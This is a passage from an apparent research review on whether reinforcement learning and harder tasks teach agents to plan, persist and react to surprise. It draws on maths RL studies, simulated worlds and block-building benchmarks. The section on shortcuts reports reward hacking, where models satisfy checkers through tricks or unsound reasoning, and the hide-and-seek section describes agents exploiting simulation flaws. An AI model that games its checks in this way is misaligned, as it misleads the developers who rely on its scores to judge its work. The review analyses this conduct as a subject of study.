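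A more serious limitation concerns long tasks. Suppose RL only makes existing steps more reliable, raising the success rate of each from 80 to 99 per cent. On a 20-step task, the original model would succeed at least once in 256 attempts about 95 per cent of the time, so pass@256 would show almost no new ability. On a 100-step task, the original model would have about a one in five billion chance of success per attempt, while the trained model would have a 37 per cent chance. Making each step more reliable can therefore amount to a new ability on long tasks.

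Motwani and colleagues found something like this when they tested the curriculum-trained model on chains of six, seven and eight problems, all longer than any in its training. It still outperformed the original model when each had 128 attempts, whereas a model trained by RL on single problems gained almost nothing. Mingjie Liu and colleagues also argued, in *ProRL* (2025), that prolonged RL can add abilities, and Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued the same year that models learn new skills through RL by combining old ones.

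Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, aimed training at the edge of a model's competence. They gave the model 256 attempts at each problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed to solve them. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model could only just solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to them. They then used GRPO on a range of problems that included enough the model could sometimes solve. Across five models, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. This shows that a little teaching can get a model past its earlier limit. It doesn't show that reward alone would do so, because training on a teacher's solutions by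 itself widens the range of problems a model can solve.

The question was still open in October 2026, when Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find which parts of an answer account for the gain from RL. They ran a base model and its RL-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, except where the two models' top choices for the next token (a word or part of a word) differed. There, at about 4 per cent of tokens, they used the RL-trained model's choice. This hybrid scored 18.4 per cent, against 10.0 for the base model and 19.3 for the RL-trained one, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain.

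With 256 attempts, the base and RL-trained models solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6 and 61.4 per cent, as Yue and colleagues would have expected. The hybrid solved 67.5 per cent, a statistically significant lead over the RL-trained model but not quite over the base model. The choices RL had taught were therefore more useful than the RL-trained model's own coverage indicated, perhaps because the hybrid kept more of the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that RL created new lines of reasoning.

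Their results also give a reason not to infer persistence from a model's wording. The RL-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its score fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. Under another insertion rule, all 282 responses with six or more forced insertions were wrong. Stopping to reconsider helps only at the right moment, and RL seems to have made the model better at choosing when to stop and what to write next.

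The evidence so far suggests that ordinary RL on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model more reliable at problems the base model could already sometimes solve. The best evidence that training can do more than this comes from runs that lengthened the tasks or added a teacher. Most of the evidence concerns mathematics, in models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so the pattern may not hold for agents that act over many hours. If it does, harder tasks can strengthen planning or persistence in a language model only once the model already plans or persists at least occasionally, whether it learned to from pretraining, a teacher or easier tasks.

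### Shortcuts and short answers

GRPO strengthens whatever separates the better-scoring attempts from the rest, including shortcuts. Suppose a model has a 3 per cent chance of using a trick that satisfies the checker without solving the task. On the five-step task, which the model solves honestly 33 per cent of the time, about one success in twelve comes from the trick. On the 20-step task, which it solves honestly 1.2 per cent of the time, nearly three-quarters of successes do. Making a task harder can therefore shift training away from the intended skill, even while the groups remain informative. If no honest solution exists, reward can strengthen only the trick.

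One such case is a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the RL-trained model's solutions to six AIME problems that it solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. For two of the six, none of the correct answers came from sound reasoning. A checker that tests only the final answer would give those attempts full reward. This might help explain why Li and colleagues' model got worse on the hardest problems, though they did not test that explanation.

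Checkers that are themselves neural networks are easier to exploit. DeepSeek avoided them when training R1-Zero because it had seen models learn to exploit them during long runs. For the later R1 model, it needed one to judge general helpfulness, but used it only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Developers sometimes also reward brevity, since long responses cost money. Li and colleagues, for instance, added a small reward for keeping answers within a preferred range of lengths. In group-relative training, even a small length penalty can have a large effect. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy problem are correct, four short and four long. The model learns nothing from these attempts without a length penalty, but adding one gives the short attempts an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. The size of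 the penalty doesn't matter, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

The same thing happens when all eight attempts fail. The shortest failures score above average, so training would teach the model to give up sooner on problems it can't yet solve. A penalty that applied only to correct answers would avoid this. R1-Zero's reward had no length penalty, so a long correct attempt scored as well as a short one.

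## What did agents learn in simulated worlds of rising difficulty?

Maths problems can show whether training makes a model more accurate, but simulated worlds are better for studying what an agent does when it gets stuck, because researchers can watch it after each failure. Since 2003, several teams have built worlds in which learners can progress from easy tasks to hard ones, mostly without anyone scheduling the tasks.

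### Small rewards on the way to a large one

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used simulated evolution instead of RL. They filled a world called Avida with 3,600 copies of a short program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Copying introduced occasional errors, and programs with more computing time reproduced faster. A program could earn extra time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs 1 wherever they match. Performing it multiplied a program's computing time by 32, while the simplest functions doubled it.

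The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row each tried about 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million for those in the first row, so too little searching cannot explain the zero.

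The simpler functions mattered because EQU reused their instructions. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, the first program to perform EQU used 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. No single simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two the researchers left out. In the traced population, the last mutation before EQU appeared disabled a simpler function and cut the program's reproduction rate by more than half, but EQU did not work without that mutation.

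The experiment isolates the effect of rewarding easier tasks alongside a hard one. It does not test whether the order of tasks matters, because every reward was available from the start. The result fits the earlier point that a reward cannot strengthen anything if no agent earns it. But the programs evolved to perform logic functions, not to plan, and the researchers did not test them on new tasks.

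### Inventing the next task

The Avida researchers chose the nine functions in advance, whereas Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a system that would invent its own tasks. It searches for a new task together with a change to its problem-solving program. It accepts the pair if the old program fails at the task and the changed program succeeds while still doing everything learned before. Because the search tries simple pairs first, the next task is roughly the simplest one the system cannot yet solve. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task. Schmidhuber hoped such a system would find it easier and easier to solve problems set by other people. The paper mainly describes the method and leaves the experiments to separate papers.

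In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built a similar system for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker crosses obstacle courses that can include gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. It earns points mainly for moving forward. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. To solve a course, it must reach the end with at least 230 points.

POET begins with a flat course and an untrained walker. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can make altered copies of that course. It keeps a copy only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones. Each course has its own walker, which continues to train there. POET also regularly tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker when another does better there.

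The researchers trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved, with five runs per course. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers had learned to move forward until they reached a difficult obstacle and then freeze.

Freezing made sense under this scoring rule. Suppose a walker has 18 points when it reaches the only gap on a course. It keeps them if it stops, finishes on −82 if it jumps and falls, and finishes on 230 if it clears the gap. Jumping gives a higher average score than stopping only if it succeeds more than about 32 per cent of the time, and a beginner cannot manage that. Training on a course that was too hard had therefore strengthened a tendency to give up.

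The researchers also tried a simpler curriculum, in which an algorithm started a walker on flat ground and gradually made the obstacles more like those of a target course. This often worked for the least difficult targets but failed for the harder ones. Each walker had as many training steps as POET had used on the sequence of courses leading to that target. The comparison still favours POET, because it was training walkers on up to 20 courses at once and the targets were all courses it had happened to solve. Wang and colleagues accept that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance.

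In a cleaner comparison, POET ran without the exchange of walkers but was otherwise unchanged, and it solved none of the courses in the hardest category, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. In one exchange, a harder course helped a walker find a better solution to an easy one. A walker that shuffled along flat ground on its knees was copied to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand. POET later moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, while the kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

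These exchanges show that skills carried over between courses within a run, but each walker was still a specialist. Its network had only about 2,800 weights and no memory from one moment to the next, so it could not store a plan or remember a failed attempt. Rising difficulty produced agile movement because that was enough to complete the courses. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledged that balancing creativity with optimisation was still difficult in the original demonstration.

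### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Opponents that learn can also make a task harder. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders scored 1 at each moment when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers scored the opposite. The hiders had the first 40 per cent of each game to prepare. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but received no direct reward for doing so.

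At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and about 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers did not expect any further strategies. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

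Training produced these new routes gradually, with millions of games between one strategy and the next. Although the sequence resembles a persistent seeker looking for another way in, it does not show that a seeker who found the ramps locked could work out another route during the same game.

The sequence of strategies depended on both the amount of experience used in each update and how much the world varied. Halving that experience made little difference to the number of games needed, but runs with a quarter or an eighth of the usual amount never got as far as locking the ramps. When the researchers randomised the world less, fewer strategies appeared. Neither comparison isolates the effect of opponents becoming more skilful.

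The researchers also tested whether the skills were useful elsewhere by training hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same kind of world. They compared these agents with others that started from scratch or had previously been rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, such as locking boxes in an order they had to discover. They were slightly worse at keeping track of hidden boxes than the agents rewarded for exploring. When building a shelter around an object, they reached the same final score as agents that started from scratch but learned slightly more slowly, even though they had practised building shelters over millions of games.

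Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to reuse easily. They had also reset the network's last layer before the tests, which may have erased some of what the agents could do. When they tested agents from different stages of training, those from later stages, when play was more sophisticated, had better memory but did no better on the building tasks, so more advanced play had not made the agents better at handling objects in general.

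Competition also led agents to exploit flaws in the simulation. The seekers could ride boxes only because the simulation let agents move themselves without touching the ground, and some hiders escaped the play area behind a shield of boxes. Baker and colleagues thought the game was unlikely to produce a seventh stage, so the difficulty would probably stop rising even with more training.

### Trial and error in XLand

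*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) introduced XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds with a much wider range of games. Each task combines a landscape, a set of players and a goal such as "hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one". An agent can see its goal but not its points. It earns one point for each time step at which the goal holds, up to 900 in a two-minute game.

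Most tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn much from, so the researchers filtered them during training. For each proposed task, the system ran ten attempts by the agent and ten by a player that acted at random. It kept the task if the random player did badly and the agent reliably beat it but rarely scored highly. The filter's settings also changed during training. Over time, the agents faced stronger opponents and goals that required more changes to the world, although the researchers had not designed the system to increase either.

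Removing only the filter lowered the agents' performance by about 65 per cent. Every version trained for 20 billion steps, so the amount of training does not explain the difference. This is good evidence that the choice of tasks matters. But the filter removed both easy and hard tasks and changed the mix in other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether tasks had to get harder over time or only had to suit the agent at each moment.

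The final agent earned at least some reward on every test task kept out of training that a human could solve. It also played versions of capture the flag that it had never seen. Its skills transferred much more broadly than those of the hide-and-seek agents, though all the tests used the same physics, controls and kinds of goal.

Some of its behaviour looked like persistence. In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could not arise in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near the other two but those two were not near each other. It moved the cubes around for most of a minute, found a suitable arrangement and stopped.

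Stooke and colleagues are unsure whether the agent in these examples was looking for a ramp or simply moving objects around because it did not know what to do. Moving objects at random until the goal is reached would count as persistence, but it requires no planning. The examples are also case studies, so they do not show how often the agent succeeded this way.

The final agent's habit of moving things around may come as much from an early reward scheme as from rising difficulty. In the first two of five rounds of training, agents earned rewards for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. The researchers chose this scheme to encourage agents to change their surroundings. Each later round began by imitating the best agent from the round before, so the habit may have carried over.

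In another example, the agent was taking a black pyramid to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. It switched to placing the pyramid beside the sphere, which also counted as success. But the designers had built a component into the network that estimated the value of each option and focused on the best one, so the switch does not show that training alone taught the agent to compare alternatives.

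### Learning over several attempts

XLand's successor, XLand2, has about 25 billion possible tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent trained in XLand2 that could improve over repeated attempts at a new task. The researchers tested AdA and human players on 30 tasks that AdA had not seen in training. Both scored higher with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as fast as the people, especially over the first few attempts.

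AdA improved during the test itself, whereas in hide-and-seek the new strategies came from millions of further training games. An agent that does better on its third attempt at an unfamiliar task must have used something from the first two. The comparison with people shows how fast AdA adapted, but it does not show whether difficulty, variety or the amount of training made it able to. (Whether such agents also notice when the rules change is a separate matter.)

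Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because its tasks were not rich enough and its network was too small.

They use AdA to illustrate a formal definition of open-endedness. Imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of items, such as successive versions of an agent, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The series is novel if, for any fixed t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ that is harder to predict:

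ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always helps, so that for any t < t′ < T,

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

An open-ended system must satisfy both conditions. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because, once the observer has learned the static's distribution, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise is surprising at every change, but it fails the other condition because earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next. By this standard, AdA's training was open-ended for about a month.

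"Novelty" here depends on what an observer can predict, not on how far a task differs from an agent's training. A series of increasingly surprising reflexes could satisfy the definition, so satisfying it would not show that an agent plans.

### Language models and building blocks

Language models start with far more knowledge than any of these agents. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models would experiment when their knowledge was not enough. The benchmark gives an agent a simulated robot arm, some cubes and a list of target positions for them. In the first version, described on Princeton University's *BuilderBench* page, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote plans without touching the cubes and solved none of five tasks.

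A 2026 revision allowed models to interact with the blocks. The researchers tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, either in one attempt or in three with written notes carried over between attempts. With notes, the models solved more than 90 per cent of the 23 easy tasks on average. The best agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, solved 2 of the 27 hard ones.

A task counted as easy if an agent could solve it by repeatedly picking up cubes and putting them down, however many steps that took, so building a tall stack could be easy. The hard tasks required a further discovery, such as using a spare cube as a counterweight or building temporary scaffolding. The gap between the two scores therefore suggests that discovering a method was a bigger obstacle for these models than carrying out many steps.

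One hard task is to build a T from three cubes, each 4 centimetres wide. The two upper cubes sit side by side, with their centres 2 centimetres from the middle of the lower cube. Each centre is directly above an edge of the lower cube, so even a slight nudge tips an upper cube off. If the builder turns the lower cube by 45 degrees, two of its corners, which are 2.8 centimetres from the middle, extend past these centres and support them.

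Claude Opus 4.6 did not find this solution. In its first attempt, it put an upper cube in the same unstable position three times. It then wrote in its notes that the two upper cubes might hold each other up. By the third attempt, it was holding one of them in the gripper to get two of the three cubes in place, and it concluded that nothing better was possible. Like Fabre's most rigid wasp, it kept trying without changing the part of its method that was failing.

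In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach (2026) examined four such failures and concluded that the agent almost always took the action it expected to solve the task immediately. It rarely did anything just to gain information. When packing four cubes tightly together, for example, it attributed its errors to an inaccurate grip but never tested that explanation.

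Their own examples include an exception. Asked to place two cubes in mid-air, Claude guessed that an invisible base might support them and planned in its notes to test this by putting a cube there to see whether it stayed. The hypothesis was poor, because cubes had already fallen to the ground at that spot, but it was an attempt to find something out. When the idea failed, Claude dropped it and settled for a partial solution. It never came up with holding both cubes in the gripper at once, which would have worked.

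The models received written coordinates instead of pictures, which may have made the geometry harder. Ghugare and colleagues reply that the same models handled easy tasks with up to nine cubes. The researchers ran each model only once per task, and three attempts leave little room to experiment. The scores date from March 2026, and developers have since released stronger models, so the scores don't establish a limit on what language models can do.

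The BuilderBench researchers did not train these language models on the blocks or compare models with different training, so BuilderBench does not test how rising difficulty affects an agent. They did train other agents from scratch with several RL algorithms. These agents earned partial credit for moving cubes closer to their targets, but none succeeded on more complex tasks, even with no more than four cubes. Another algorithm chose its own practice goals, favouring those with the most uncertain outcomes, and still made almost no progress on tasks with three cubes. Practising at the edge of its ability is evidently not always enough for an agent to learn such tasks, at least with the amounts of training used here.

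A benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives agents a clearer reason to explore. By default, an agent plays the game Earthborne Rangers ten times, and its score is the better of its last two results. Epoch AI tells the agent that it can use the earlier playthroughs to explore and learn, and encourages it to take notes. Epoch AI also compares each model's score with what its general ability would predict, which helps distinguish a model that is unusually good at this game from one that is more capable overall.

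## Do trained agents notice when their expectations fail?

An agent can learn an unfamiliar task quickly, as AdA did, and still lack surprise-tracking, so that it carries on as before when something that used to work stops working. Developers can build surprise into the training procedure, but the argument about hard tasks requires surprise-tracking to appear in agents that earn reward only for doing the task.

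### Surprise as a training signal

A curiosity reward encourages an agent to reach situations that it predicts badly. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, used one to train a world model before setting the agent any task. To estimate where the model was likely to be wrong, they trained several networks on the same experience and measured how much the networks' predictions disagreed. If three networks predict that a pushed block will slide 1, 2 and 3 metres, the variance of their predictions is 0.67. If they predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres, it is about 0.007. Disagreement also helps to distinguish ignorance from chance, because networks that have seen enough coin tosses all predict the same average.

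The exploring agent earned reward for reaching places where the networks disagreed. A curriculum called WAKER applied the same measure to whole environments. It picked the next environment at random a fifth of the time and otherwise favoured those with the largest estimated error. The researchers then trained policies for specific tasks inside the finished world model and averaged each policy's score over the worst 10 of 100 random environments. On a block-sorting task, the results were:

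| How training chose environments | Score |
|---|---|
| Largest estimated error (WAKER) | 0.71 |
| Gradually widening range | 0.43 |
| Random | 0.40 |
| Most complex environment only | 0.24 |

Gradually widening the range is the closest of these to an ordinary curriculum of increasing difficulty, and it barely beat random choice. WAKER also moved towards complex environments but kept sampling others. WAKER's lead over random choice was smaller for a simulated robot walking over rough ground, where it scored 818 points and random choice scored 749.

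The curriculum used surprise to decide what data to collect. The finished policies got no reward for noticing wrong predictions, so their scores show they had a better world model, but they may still have relied on it too much.

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to seek information. On entering a new environment, the agent tries actions that should reveal hidden properties, such as lifting cubes that may differ in weight. Training favours actions that would lead to clearly different observations for different values of the hidden property. The agent does investigate its surroundings, but because its designers wrote that into the objective, this is not evidence that training on hard tasks would have the same effect.

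### Learning to learn

Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) use a recurrent network, which has a memory it updates at every step. Each episode starts with a blank memory and a new task from the same family. Unlike networks in ordinary RL, this one receives its last reward as an input, along with its last action. An RL algorithm slowly adjusts the weights across thousands of tasks. The researchers then freeze the weights, so any improvement within a new task must come from the network's memory.

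One such family is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. After training on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, the best networks lost less reward to wrong choices than two standard algorithms for this problem, though they fell short of the best possible method. Without the reward input, the networks did no better than chance.

In another experiment, reward also taught a network to give up points for information. Nine slot machines gave 1 point, one gave 5, and an eleventh gave at most 1, but the amount revealed which machine gave 5. The network learned to pull the eleventh machine first. An agent that does this averages about 20.6 points over five pulls, compared with 11 for one that tries the other machines in turn until it finds the good one. The language models in BuilderBench rarely did anything like this, but the network's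 task was easier because the informative machine was in the same place in every episode.

An agent also has to decide how much one surprise should change its mind. A common rule updates an estimate V after each result r by

V ← V + α(r − V)

where r − V is the surprise and α is the learning rate. Suppose an agent estimates that a machine pays out 80 per cent of the time, and then it fails three times running. With α at 0.1, the estimate falls to 58 per cent, and with α at 0.5, it falls to 10. The slow learner will waste many pulls if the machine has broken, while the fast learner will abandon a good machine after a little bad luck. The best rate depends on how often things change.

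*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a network would adjust its learning rate by itself. The task's pay-out probabilities held steady in some periods and fluctuated in others, and the network could tell which kind of period it was in only from the results. With its weights frozen, it learned faster in the volatile periods, as human volunteers had in an earlier experiment. About 37 per cent of the units in its memory tracked how volatile the task was. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most strongly, the network learned more slowly, which is good evidence that it was using this information.

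The network learned to track surprise even though it was rewarded only for pay-outs. But the volatility shifted in many of its training episodes, which gave it the chance to learn this. The experiment does not show that a network trained only on steady machines would cope when one broke.

Harder tasks did not produce better learners either. In the 2016 study, Wang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of machines that paid out 90 and 10 per cent of the time (easy), 75 and 25 per cent (medium) or 60 and 40 per cent (hard). Networks trained on easy or medium pairs did as well on hard pairs as networks trained on hard ones, or slightly better. Networks trained only on hard pairs did relatively poorly on the others. This may be because a pay-out from a hard pair is much weaker evidence of which machine is better. It favours one machine by 1.5 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for an easy pair, so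 a network trained on hard pairs should learn to react less to each result.

### The best response to surprise, within limits

In theory, these networks should weigh evidence well. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyses meta-learning using Bayesian statistics, in which an agent starts with a probability for each possible state of affairs, called its prior, and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Training scores a network on its average performance over many tasks. An agent achieves the highest possible average if its prior matches how often each task occurs and it updates correctly. Training should therefore push the network towards behaving like that agent, even if nobody has written down the prior.

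Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked this on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all small enough that they could calculate the optimum. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agent. The researchers could also translate a network's memory into the optimal agent's running totals and get nearly the same outputs. Translating the other way worked less well, probably because the networks remembered unnecessary details. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are equivalent for predicting a coin, but a network may store them differently.

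The optimal behavior depends on the tasks in training, however. An agent that never encountered a broken machine in training has no reason to give that possibility any weight, and if its prior probability is zero, no number of failures will raise it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) raises the related problem that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were, so they don't become more cautious merely because a situation is unfamiliar. The paper reports that changing the meta-training procedure can make agents sensitive to such gaps in their knowledge. Mikulik and colleagues also note that training may not reach the optimum in more complex tasks.

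### The key and the hammer

Language models learn a prior from text before any RL begins, and usually no one can say exactly what that prior is. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing all the training text themselves.

The models play a text game in which obstacles block the exit from a room. One is a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. Normally the key works 80 per cent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works but the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so when the key fails, the message doesn't show whether the key jammed or the lock changed.

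Let ν be the proportion of games in which the lock has changed. After k failures with the key, the probability that it has changed is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^k)

because a changed lock always defeats the key, while a normal one does so k times running with probability 0.2^k. If ν is 5 per cent, the probability rises to 21 per cent after one failure, 57 after two and 87 after three. When a single try remains, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so switching is better once π passes about 44 per cent. For this chest, the best policy is to try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

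The researchers trained small language models on 9 million games played by a scripted player. After each failure, this player switched to the hammer with probability π(k), so after two failures it switched 57 per cent of the time. The models learned to hedge in the same way. The researchers then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often a model chose the hammer over the key:

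| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Probability that it has changed | Hammer, before RL | Hammer, after RL | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | hammer |

RL made the models switch more often when switching improves their chances of winning and less often when it doesn't, although it might have made them more stubborn, since the key wins most games. They changed this way because hedging wastes attempts. On the last try after two failures, always choosing the hammer wins 57 per cent of the time, always choosing the key wins 35 per cent, and hedging wins 47 per cent. On new problems, RL closed between 74 and 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

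The models already tracked surprise before RL because they had learned from a player that did. RL changed how decisively they acted on it.

### When switching is rare

The researchers then made early switching rarer in the training text by replacing most of the scripted player's games with those of a slower player. This player kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which would be too late to win during RL. Across seven levels of rarity, the share of decisions after two failures that were switches ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000. The researchers did 30 RL runs at each level and tested every model on nine pairs of obstacles and tools. They counted a run as taking off if the model learned to switch on more than half of the pairs.

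At the highest rate, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. At rates of 1 in 232 or lower, none of the 90 runs did, and RL cut the models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. Of all 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine pairs, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some.

In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching to it there rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned something general, such as "when the usual tool fails, try the other one". That is closer to a disposition than to nine separate skills, though all nine pairs follow the same pattern. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suspect that one mechanism in the network controls switching in all nine pairs, but they have not looked for it.

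### Counting the groups that succeed

Under GRPO, an agent can learn to switch from a group of attempts only if at least one of them switches and wins. If each attempt has probability q of switching and winning, a group of N attempts includes at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Summing this over all groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could calculate before RL began. About one run in ten learned to switch when this number was 10, about half when it was 35, and about nine in ten when it was 80.

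The count explains why large groups did worse. Suppose a switch can succeed in one problem in 40, where the lock has changed and enough moves remain, and the model switches and wins in 4 per cent of its attempts at such problems. Each run makes 102,400 attempts. The first four columns below follow from these invented figures, and the last gives the experiment's results at the most frequent level of switching.

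| Attempts per group | Groups | Groups that could reward a switch | Expected successful groups | Runs that took off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 640 | 96 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 160 | 77 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 40 | 37 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 10 | 10 | 1 of 10 |

A second win in the same group adds little, so large groups waste some of the wins they contain.

Presenting the same 400 problems eight times, still in groups of 256, raised the number of runs that took off from 1 in 10 to all 10. More training also helped agents learn the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs took off, very close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. Dividing the same amount of training into eight short runs worked less well than one long run. At least one short run took off in only 3 of 10 tries, compared with 9 of 10 uninterrupted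 runs.

They also tested twelve variations in training method and model size. With a lower learning rate, for example, runs needed two to three times as many successful groups. In every variation, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems did.

Training therefore strengthens a response to surprise only if the model already tries that response and it leads to reward often enough. Making a task harder by lengthening it can thus prevent a model from learning to react to surprise, unless the trainers add attempts or start with shorter tasks. Suppose the hammer only opened the way to ten more steps, each of which the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Switching would then lead to reward about a ninth as often. With groups of four, the expected number of successful groups would fall from 96 to about 11, and if the same relationship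 held, the chance of switching taking off would fall from about 95 to 11 per cent. Novelty, by contrast, is necessary for learning to switch, because if the lock never changed, switching would never be rewarded and the model could not learn it through practice.

Because the pattern is all-or-nothing, two runs with identical settings can end at opposite extremes near the threshold. A single run therefore provides little evidence about the training method, whether or not the agent learns to adapt.

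The largest of these models had 85 million weights, and their language had 108 words. The only surprise was the model's own action failing, and an alternative always lay beside the obstacle, whereas a coding agent whose command fails has to think of an alternative itself. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and this training method. The researchers also tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, a public language model with 7 billion weights. After one failure, it switched 95 per cent of the time when its prior for the usual tool was weak and 74 per cent when it was strong. But it won only 60 per cent of ordinary games, losing mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they could not test how RL affected it.

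### Large models and changed rules

Several groups have tested larger models on tools or rules that change without warning. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives agents tools with meaningless names, so they must find out what each one does. Leading models did this well while the tools stayed the same, but struggled when the tools' functions changed or when a tool failed temporarily. An agent needs to retry a tool that has failed temporarily, but relearn one whose function has changed. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), the departments of a simulated organisation retire and replace their tools. The best system completed 42.3 per cent of tasks, but the changes account for only part of the failures, because agents also had to search a large collection of poorly described tools.

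*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of an unannounced rule change from other difficulties. Agents choose among four actions in settings such as medicine or cybersecurity. A hidden rule determines which action is best, and agents can test cases of their own to work it out. Partway through, the rule changes. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9.

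Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score of the eight models by 6.2 points. Letting agents still see the cases they had already answered, as well as the ones they had chosen to test, raised it by 9.4, so collecting evidence was at least as large an obstacle as the rule change. More testing did not guarantee a better result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tested the most cases, 113 on average, but scored only 52.9. The models that did best overall were also the best at identifying what had changed, but even Gemini scored only 63.7 per cent on that.

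In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence about where adaptation fails. They took computer tasks that agents carry out by typing commands and identified assumptions that successful solutions depended on, such as being able to save files in a particular folder. They then broke one assumption without warning the agents, for instance by making the folder read-only. They kept the altered task only if the old solution failed and another worked.

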